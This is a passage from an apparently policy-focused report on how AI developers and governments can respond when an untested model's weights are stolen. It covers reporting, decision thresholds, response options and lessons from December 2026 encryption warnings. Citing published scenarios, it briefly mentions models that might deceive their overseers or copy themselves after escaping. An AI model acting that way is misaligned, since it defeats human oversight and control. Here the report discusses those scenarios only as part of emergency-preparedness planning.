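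Managers may also fear that the report itself will leak. The thief could then learn that the developer has noticed the theft, and other governments could learn that a copy exists. The state laws exempt these reports from public records requests, and Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center has a secure portal for submitting them. But California can pass a report on to its legislature, its governor or the federal government, and it could leak from any of them. Hackers could also steal it from a government system. In January 2024, hackers got into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants, although CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything. A developer can reduce this risk by filing the basic facts in writing and giving the test results in person to officials with security clearance.

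The danger of leaks is a better argument against public disclosure than against confidential reports. In May 2025, five American banking associations asked the SEC to withdraw Item 1.05, partly because criminals could use it to pressure their victims. One ransomware group had already tried this in November 2023 by complaining to the SEC that a company it claimed to have hacked had not disclosed the attack. A thief who wanted money could threaten an AI developer in the same way.

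Finally, the company may be wrong. An engineer's unusual download may turn out to be an authorised backup, and a security team that has alarmed the government over a backup will be slower to call next time. How sure the team should be before calling depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If B is the benefit of warning officials early about a real theft, and C is the cost of a false alarm, the team should call when the probability of a real theft is higher than:

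C / (B + C)

If the benefit of an early warning is ten times the harm of a false alarm, the probability threshold for reporting is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Waiting for near certainty makes sense only if a false alarm does far more harm than a missed theft. That seems unlikely for a confidential call, though it may be true of a public announcement.

If managers decide not to report a theft, an employee still might. The California and Illinois laws protect employees who work on these risks and report them to the authorities, if those employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. A government that learns of a theft from an employee will probably trust the company's later estimates less.

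### The case for telling officials early

The Cipher Brief's article argues most bluntly for involving the government. It warns that Chinese hackers who target a company's internal models could come to know more about advanced American AI than US national security leaders do. Those leaders might not learn that a powerful model exists until someone has stolen it and turned it into a weapon.

When an untested model is stolen undetected, neither the thief nor officials know what it can do, but the thief can start running it while officials may not know it exists. If the developer discovers the theft and waits for firm test results before reporting it, the thief's advantage grows. OpenAI took 25 days to get from a serious suspicion about GPT-6 Astra to a firm classification. Epoch AI put the average lead of the best closed models over open-weight ones at about four months, so a similar wait would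 use up about a fifth of the time in which a typical stolen model is most valuable to a thief.

The argument is weaker for models that officials have already examined. The British and American institutes test some models before release, and OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra weeks before launching it. But access for testers is largely voluntary, and Anthropic declined to give AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The state laws only partly fill the gap. They require large developers to send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. If nobody has assessed a model, there is nothing to summarise, so officials are likely to know least about untested models. The summaries also go to state agencies, whose job isn't to track foreign hackers.

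Intelligence agencies can begin a search only when they know what to look for. The developer has the logs from its own network, and an agency may recognise the rented server that received the data or have sources inside the group that controls it. The Cipher Brief recommends that intelligence agencies quickly warn AI companies about foreign attempts to steal their models, through classified briefings if necessary. These warnings would be better if companies reported thefts, since an intruder who has stolen from one developer may already be inside another's network.

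Early reporting has limits. No agency can be confident of recovering every copy, and officials who receive a vague first report may be unable to act on it for several days. The Cipher Brief's article is an advocacy piece for closer cooperation between government and industry, and it gives no example of an early report reducing the harm from a stolen model. Official statistics will not provide one soon either. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary of critical safety incidents as due on 1 January 2027. Because the definition of such incidents excludes thefts that have injured nobody, the summary could list no thefts even if several had occurred.

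How much an early report helps also depends on whether the right person reads it. New York and Illinois will require large developers to give officials the names of three contacts, in order of priority. Developers, in turn, need the names of officials who have the clearance to discuss an unreleased model and who will answer the phone at night and on weekends.

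## Choosing a response before the assessment is finished

Officials will have to choose a response before the testers have finished. OpenAI needed 25 days to classify GPT-6 Astra, and a capable thief might have a stolen model running within that time. Some responses take a few hours' work and are easy to undo, so officials can choose them on very little evidence. They need to know much more about the model and the thief before trying a response that could start a conflict between states.

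### Options by cost and reversibility

The table lists seven measures, roughly in order of cost.

| Measure | Likely cost | Can officials reverse it? | What they must know about the model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing access | Low | Yes, within hours | Nothing |
| Warning selected defenders | Low | They can correct a warning but not recall it | Which kinds of harm are plausible |
| Diplomatic contact | Low, unless it goes wrong | Partly | That the loss is serious enough to raise |
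| Urgent patching | Moderate | Partly | Which software the model can probably attack |
| Public warning | Moderate to high | No | An ability that testers have checked |
| Legal action and sanctions | High | Slowly | Little for a prosecution, more for sanctions |
| Covert disruption of the thief's copy | Very high | No | A confirmed, severe ability that free models lack |

**Closing access.** *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five ways to restrict a model that people are already using: blocking particular users, limiting how often anyone can query it, removing features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting it down. None of these affects a thief's copy, because the developer doesn't control it. After a theft, the main reason to close access is to stop the intruder from coming back for a later, stronger checkpoint.

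The developer should not lock everyone out of the model, because its testers need it. Withdrawing a similar model that is already on sale would deprive defenders of a tool without affecting the thief. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that finds people using its model to destabilise a small country. The company restores an hourly limit on prompts but exempts safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, that it approved in advance. A developer could keep a similar list of pre-approved testers and investigators.

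**Warning selected defenders.** Officials can confidentially warn a few organisations before any test results are in. They might tell the makers of major browsers and operating systems that someone has stolen a model, that nobody has tested it, and that its predecessor could build working attacks on test software. If they are worried about biological misuse, they might warn companies that make DNA to order. The list has to be short to limit the risk of a leak. If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with ten recipients and 63 per cent with a hundred.

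**Diplomatic contact.** A government that suspects a foreign state can raise the theft with it privately. The state will probably deny it, but both sides have an interest in keeping the weights away from criminals, and the government could ask for help with that without demanding a confession. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that countries set up ways to communicate quickly about AI emergencies. The message doesn't need to describe the model's abilities, and it shouldn't, because the recipient may be the thief.

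**Urgent patching.** The developer can use its own copy of the model to search widely used software for flaws and report them to the software's owners. The thief's copy would probably find many of the same flaws. But attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw, as Claude Mythos Preview did with Firefox and Windows, so the owners need a plan to get fixes installed quickly. Hurried changes can also bring down important systems. For equipment that nobody can fix at once, officials can recommend isolation and monitoring. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) gave this advice for another purpose in December 2026. A hospital can reconnect an isolated scanner if the tests of the model's capabilities come back negative.

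**Public warning.** A public warning reaches far more people, but it also reaches the thief, and officials can't take it back. It is most useful when the public can do something about the danger. People can install updates to protect themselves from hacking, but they can do little about the risk that the thief will get the model's help with a biological weapon.

Legal action and sanctions depend mainly on knowing who the thief is. A prosecutor can charge someone with stealing the model's files regardless of what the model can do, though the evidence presented in court may reveal how investigators found the suspect. Officials need a better idea of how dangerous the model is to decide how severe sanctions should be. Governments can also name a culprit without punishing anyone. On 8 September 2026, NSA, the FBI and CISA publicly accused AI companies based in China of distilling American models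 on an industrial scale.

**Covert disruption.** An intelligence agency might break into the thief's machines and delete or corrupt the weights. It would have to find and destroy every copy. If the thief has five copies and the agency has an independent 80 per cent chance of destroying each, it has only a 33 per cent chance of destroying them all. A partial success shows the thief that someone knows where the model is, and a foreign state may retaliate. The operation also achieves very little if the thief can download an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability.

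### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a serious cyberattack would do 1,000 units of harm, and each possible measure would prevent all of it. In the earlier examples, the chance of such an attack within 60 days is 4.5 per cent before testing, 1.8 per cent after a negative test and 12.9 per cent after a positive one. A measure is worth taking if its drawbacks, measured in the same units, are smaller than the expected harm it prevents, which is the chance of the attack multiplied by 1,000.

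| | Before testing | After a negative test | After a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 45 | 18 | 129 |
| Measure costing 10 | Worth taking | Worth taking | Worth taking |
| Measure costing 30 | Worth taking | Not worth taking | Worth taking |
| Measure costing 100 | Not worth taking | Not worth taking | Worth taking |

The 10-unit measure might be a confidential warning to software companies. Officials should take this measure at once, because no test result would change that decision. The 100-unit measure, perhaps a package of sanctions, should wait for a positive result, but officials can prepare it in the meantime. In this example, a positive result has a 24.5 per cent chance and would make the measure worth 29 units more than it costs. The expected gain from having it available is therefore about 7 units. If the sanctions would not otherwise be ready in time, officials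 could reasonably spend up to about 7 units preparing them.

The 30-unit measure is the hardest to decide. It is worth taking now, but officials would regret it after a negative test. If they cannot undo it, taking it immediately gains 45 − 30 = 15 units on average. Waiting, and acting only on a positive result, gains:

0.245 × (129 − 30) ≈ 24

Waiting is therefore better if no attack happens in the meantime, but acting immediately is better if more than about 29 per cent of the expected harm would come before the result arrives. If the risk is spread evenly over 60 days, officials would reach that point after about 17 days, so they should wait for a two-week test but not for one that takes as long as OpenAI's classification of Astra. If the thief needs a few weeks to get the model running, the risk comes later and the case for waiting is stronger.

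If officials can undo the measure, they can start it now and stop if tests show the model is less dangerous than they feared. Suppose the measure is keeping vulnerable hospital systems off the internet, which costs half a unit a day, or 30 units over the whole 60 days. The hospitals are protected while the tests run, and if a test comes back negative on day 20, officials can end the measure at a total cost of 10 units.

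### Where the example breaks down

Few measures would prevent all the harm. After a negative test, the measure that costs 10 units is worth taking only if it prevents at least 56 per cent of the harm. Before testing, a warning that prevents 20 per cent is worth 9 units, slightly less than it costs. Officials can still justify a cheap measure before the results arrive, but they need some reason to think it will work. They also can't add up the benefits of several measures without allowing for overlap, because a hospital that has already disconnected a vulnerable machine gains much less from patching it.

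The example also leaves out what the thief could have done with a free model. Including this makes defence more attractive and covert disruption less so. Suppose, as before, that the thief had a 10 per cent chance of carrying out a similar attack with a free model, and that a dangerous stolen model raises this to 15 per cent. Destroying the stolen copy removes only the extra 5 points. The expected benefit is 15 units before testing, 6 after a negative test and 43 after a positive one, so an operation costing 100 units is not worth it in any of the three cases. Patching also protects hospitals from the free model and from other attackers, so the table understates its value.

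The figure of 1,000 units is an average, and rare disasters can raise it a lot. If one attack in 100 would do 100,000 units of harm and the rest would do 1,000, the average is 1,990. The 30-unit measure would then be worth taking even after a negative test. Officials who base their estimate on a typical attack will spend too little on protection against the worst ones. The 60-day limit also leaves out most of the risk from biology and AI research, because that risk develops more slowly.

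Finally, the example assumes that the thief would behave the same way whatever officials did. A thief who sees an urgent public warning may rush to attack before the fixes are in place. A thief whose server has been raided may post a surviving copy online out of spite, or sell it quickly.

### Should officials assume the worst?

Officials could avoid much of this calculation by treating any stolen, untested model as highly dangerous until somebody proves otherwise. This has some advantages, because forecasts and tests can both miss a dangerous ability. In the running example, a negative test result still leaves a 12 per cent chance that the model has the ability. Officials who wait for proof of danger may not get it until someone uses the model in an attack.

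Assessors in the Snowden case used this approach to protect people who might have been exposed. Officials can apply it to a stolen model with little risk when the response is to cancel credentials, start tests or fix known flaws. Acting against a foreign state on this basis is much more dangerous. Suppose a government believes that a rival has stolen a model capable of disabling power grids, and attacks the data centre that holds it. If the rival has so far used the model only to write ordinary software, its leaders will see an unprovoked attack on their territory and may strike back.

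Repeated worst-case warnings would also lose their effect. In the running example, only 30 per cent of untested models have the dangerous ability, so 70 of every 100 warnings would concern a model that lacks it. Fewer than 5 would be followed by a serious attack within 60 days. A hospital that had cancelled operations to update its computers after several of these warnings might reasonably ignore the next one. Officials can slow this loss of trust by saying in each warning that the model is untested, and by announcing the test results later.

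A third problem is that officials may tell the thief what the model is good at, which a thief without test results may not have found out yet. If the government announces that the model can break into banks, the thief knows what to try and can ask buyers for a higher price. This problem is smaller if the thief also took the developer's test results or has already used the ability in an attack. It disappears if the weights have been posted online, because thousands of people will be testing them.

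Officials should assume the worst about the model's abilities when they choose protective measures that the thief won't notice. They should require verified test results before they announce that the model has a particular ability. Before they punish or attack anyone, they should also require strong evidence of the thief's identity. They can issue a public warning to install overdue updates before the assessment is finished, as long as the warning doesn't describe the model.

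### What published theft scenarios assume

Several writers have described how governments might respond to stolen weights or to a rival's AI programme, but they mostly assume that the AI's capabilities are already known. In one of the three emergencies Wasil and colleagues describe, a foreign actor steals the weights of "a powerful AI system", so the government already knows that the model is dangerous.

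They do recognise that this knowledge might be missing. For another emergency, in which a company loses control of its model, they list factors that affect a government's ability to respond, including the previous generation's abilities and how well anyone understands the new model's. But in that scenario, the company has run many evaluations, which suggest that the model can help with AI research and is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably. An official who practised only with scenarios like these would get used to having a capability report from the start.

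*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes an even better-informed government. Chinese spies steal Agent-2, an unreleased model, in February 2027. The developer already knows that Agent-2 has roughly tripled the pace of its algorithmic research, and its safety team has found that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The developer has also demonstrated Agent-2 to American officials. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, and there is little doubt who is responsible. The president retaliates with cyberattacks on the Chinese company that has the weights, but they do little damage because China has tightened its security.

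The response is much easier to choose in the story than it would be for an untested model, because the president knows who stole the model and what it can do, and has only to decide how hard to retaliate. Even then, the attack fails. The story's explanation is plausible, since a state that steals an important model is likely to protect it well, but a fictional failure isn't evidence that a real attack would fail. If the president had known only that someone had taken a new model, ordering the same attack would have risked a conflict over a model that might have been no better than a free one.

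In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to deter each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that seems likely to achieve it. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state might begin by spying on a rival's project, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil its training, and eventually attack its data centres openly.

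This strategy requires states to know roughly what their rivals are building and where. That is realistic for a leading training project, which needs huge data centres, large amounts of electricity and many staff. A finished model is much easier to hide. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would fit on five chips, or two if compressed, and a thief can move a copy to another country in hours. The threat of sabotage might still deter a state from using a stolen model for large-scale AI research, because that takes thousands of chips, but it would do little to stop a small hacking unit from running the model on a few.

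Deterrence also requires the two sides to understand each other's view of the danger. If the developer's government fears that the stolen model could transform AI research while the thief thinks it is an ordinary coding assistant, the thief may not know which uses would provoke an attack. Wasil and colleagues recommend that countries agree on "red lines", meaning abilities or uses that they prohibit. Limits on use would help most here, because a state can promise not to use a model against hospitals before anyone knows how effective such an attack would be.

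### Warning without detail: the cryptography statements of December 2026

No government is publicly known to have issued a warning about a stolen, untested model. But American officials faced a similar communication problem in December 2026, when they asked organisations to act against a danger they would not describe. AI companies had privately told the officials about weaknesses they had discovered in some of the encryption now in use. The officials did not attribute the danger to a theft in their statements.

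On 2 December, NSA told owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. It said the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. On the same day, NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption.

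Reuters tried and failed to reconcile the statements, according to its story in Hindustan Times, *‘Do not ignore this’*. But both could be true. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam explains in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the agencies were "answering different questions". The joint statement was about current attacks, while NSA was also thinking about spies who collect encrypted data today in the hope of reading it later. A medical record that must stay private for 30 years may be at risk even if nobody can read it this year. The agencies could have prevented much of the confusion by specifying the period each statement covered.

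A government could easily contradict itself in the same way after a theft. One department might say it knows of no attacks, while another says the stolen model could become a serious danger. To avoid this, officials can put both points in one statement: "We know of no attack using this model so far. We expect test results in ten days, and until then hospitals should isolate the systems listed below."

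The NSA did not identify the companies or algorithms at risk, as Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*. Many people were already thinking of a different discovery, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, which Anthropic had published two days earlier. A US official said the NSA warning concerned something else but would not name the companies involved, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

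Outsiders soon tried to infer what the government had left unsaid. On the day the agency's new advice appeared, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared it with the agency's standing recommendations and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of algorithms, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Nobody has officially confirmed this, and the advice may have a more ordinary explanation. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency told operators to remove several methods that the government does not approve for these systems, without saying that anyone had broken them.

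Whether or not Valsorda is right, his analysis shows how protective advice can give away a secret. If officials privately tell every bank to update one program after a theft, a thief who hears of it can guess what the model can attack. Officials could hide the clue by including several unrelated updates in the same notice. This makes more work for the banks, so it is sensible only if the other updates are useful too.

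The lack of detail also left people to choose between conflicting interpretations. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes several. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both main types of current web encryption were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the upgrade a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one common elliptic curve was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

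Soghoian mainly worries that panic will push organisations into replacing their encryption without proper planning and testing. He expects a rushed change to cost far more than a planned one and to take some important systems out of service. On 3 December, NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, issued a short statement that told organisations to speed up but named no algorithms either. By then, experts were telling businesses that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that they should still upgrade quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

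The warning was still useful, because organisations could act on it without knowing the secret. NSA told them to list where they use encryption, assess the risks and deal with the most important systems first, which they would need to do whichever algorithm was weak. Well before the warning, the government had also ordered its agencies to make the change, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, so an agency that started early because of a false alarm would waste relatively little. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publicly supported the advice, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, so readers also had some evidence that people with technical knowledge took it seriously.

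After a theft, officials should look for actions that organisations already ought to be taking, such as installing overdue updates, disconnecting obsolete equipment and testing backups. A vague warning works better for these than for actions that are new, expensive or possible only with details that officials are withholding. For example, a software company can't fix a flaw if the government tells it only that one exists.

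Officials may be able to publish an independent judgement of severity even when they can't publish the evidence. Before announcing its findings, Anthropic showed them to outside cryptographers and the government. The cryptographers' review group could then explain that the new method would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. Independent testers could similarly state publicly whether a stolen model's hacking ability is above or below that of the best open-weight models, without listing the attacks it completed. The detailed results would need strong protection. CBS News points out that code-breaking methods discovered by AI companies could become targets for theft, and so could a list of a stolen model's abilities.

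### Arrangements to make before a theft

A government will choose a response more quickly, and probably more sensibly, if it has agreed in advance what evidence justifies each measure. Wasil and colleagues recommend written plans for specific AI emergencies that specify what triggers them. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide before an incident what will trigger a response and who has authority to act. The following tiers are one way to apply this to a theft.

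| Tier | Evidence | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable suspicion that someone has copied the weights | Close access, preserve evidence, start tests and call the government | The developer's head of security |
| 2 | Confirmed theft of an untested model | Warn selected defenders, use the retained copy to find flaws, temporarily isolate the most exposed systems | The developer and a lead agency |
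| 3 | A checked test result that shows a dangerous ability | Urgent patching and a public warning with instructions | The lead agency |
| 4 | A dangerous ability and strong evidence of who took the model | Sanctions, a diplomatic protest or covert disruption | The head of government |

Officials should move straight to tier 3 if the weights appear online, because anyone can then find out what the model does. Each temporary measure also needs an end date. Otherwise, a hospital's systems might still be isolated six months after a negative test because nobody wanted to take responsibility for reconnecting them. Officials could have the measures expire on the same date as the developer's estimate of the model's abilities, then decide whether to renew both.

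The plan must name the lead agency. A theft could involve the police, intelligence services, cybersecurity officials, health authorities and diplomats, and each might expect another to take charge. Wasil and colleagues propose an AI emergency unit that would forecast dangerous abilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's national security advisers. They also recommend at least one hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. In their loss-of-control scenario, some worried employees want to contact the government but don't know whom to call.

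An evaluator or inspector working inside the developer could give the government its own estimate on the first day. Wasil and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear industry, where resident inspectors work at power plants. This person would already know how far training had progressed, which tests were unfinished and what the previous model could do. The government would depend less on managers who have reasons to play down the loss, and wouldn't have to arrange access in the middle of an investigation. But inspectors who know this much would be attractive targets for spies. They should not be able to copy the weights, since most of their work doesn't require it.

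Contracts can remove other delays. O'Brien and colleagues recommend telling customers beforehand that the developer may restrict a model in an emergency, and arranging alternatives for those who depend on it. Independent testers also need their terms and access settled in advance. Software companies need a confidential way to receive reports of flaws that the developer finds using its retained copy of the model.

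Drills show whether people can follow the plan. Wasil and colleagues want governments to hold them regularly and revise the plan when a drill goes badly. A useful drill for this kind of theft would start with a call late on a Friday and give officials no capability report. On the second day, the developer might change its account of which checkpoint is missing. On the fourth day, officials could receive a negative result from a hacking test. A week later, they could learn of a successful attack that the test missed because it ended too early.

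The organisers should record how long it takes to reach someone who can order each measure, and whether participants say the model lacks an ability that nobody has tested. They should also include a false alarm, in which the suspected theft turns out to be an authorised backup. Officials could then practise retracting their warnings to other organisations and reopening the systems they had closed.
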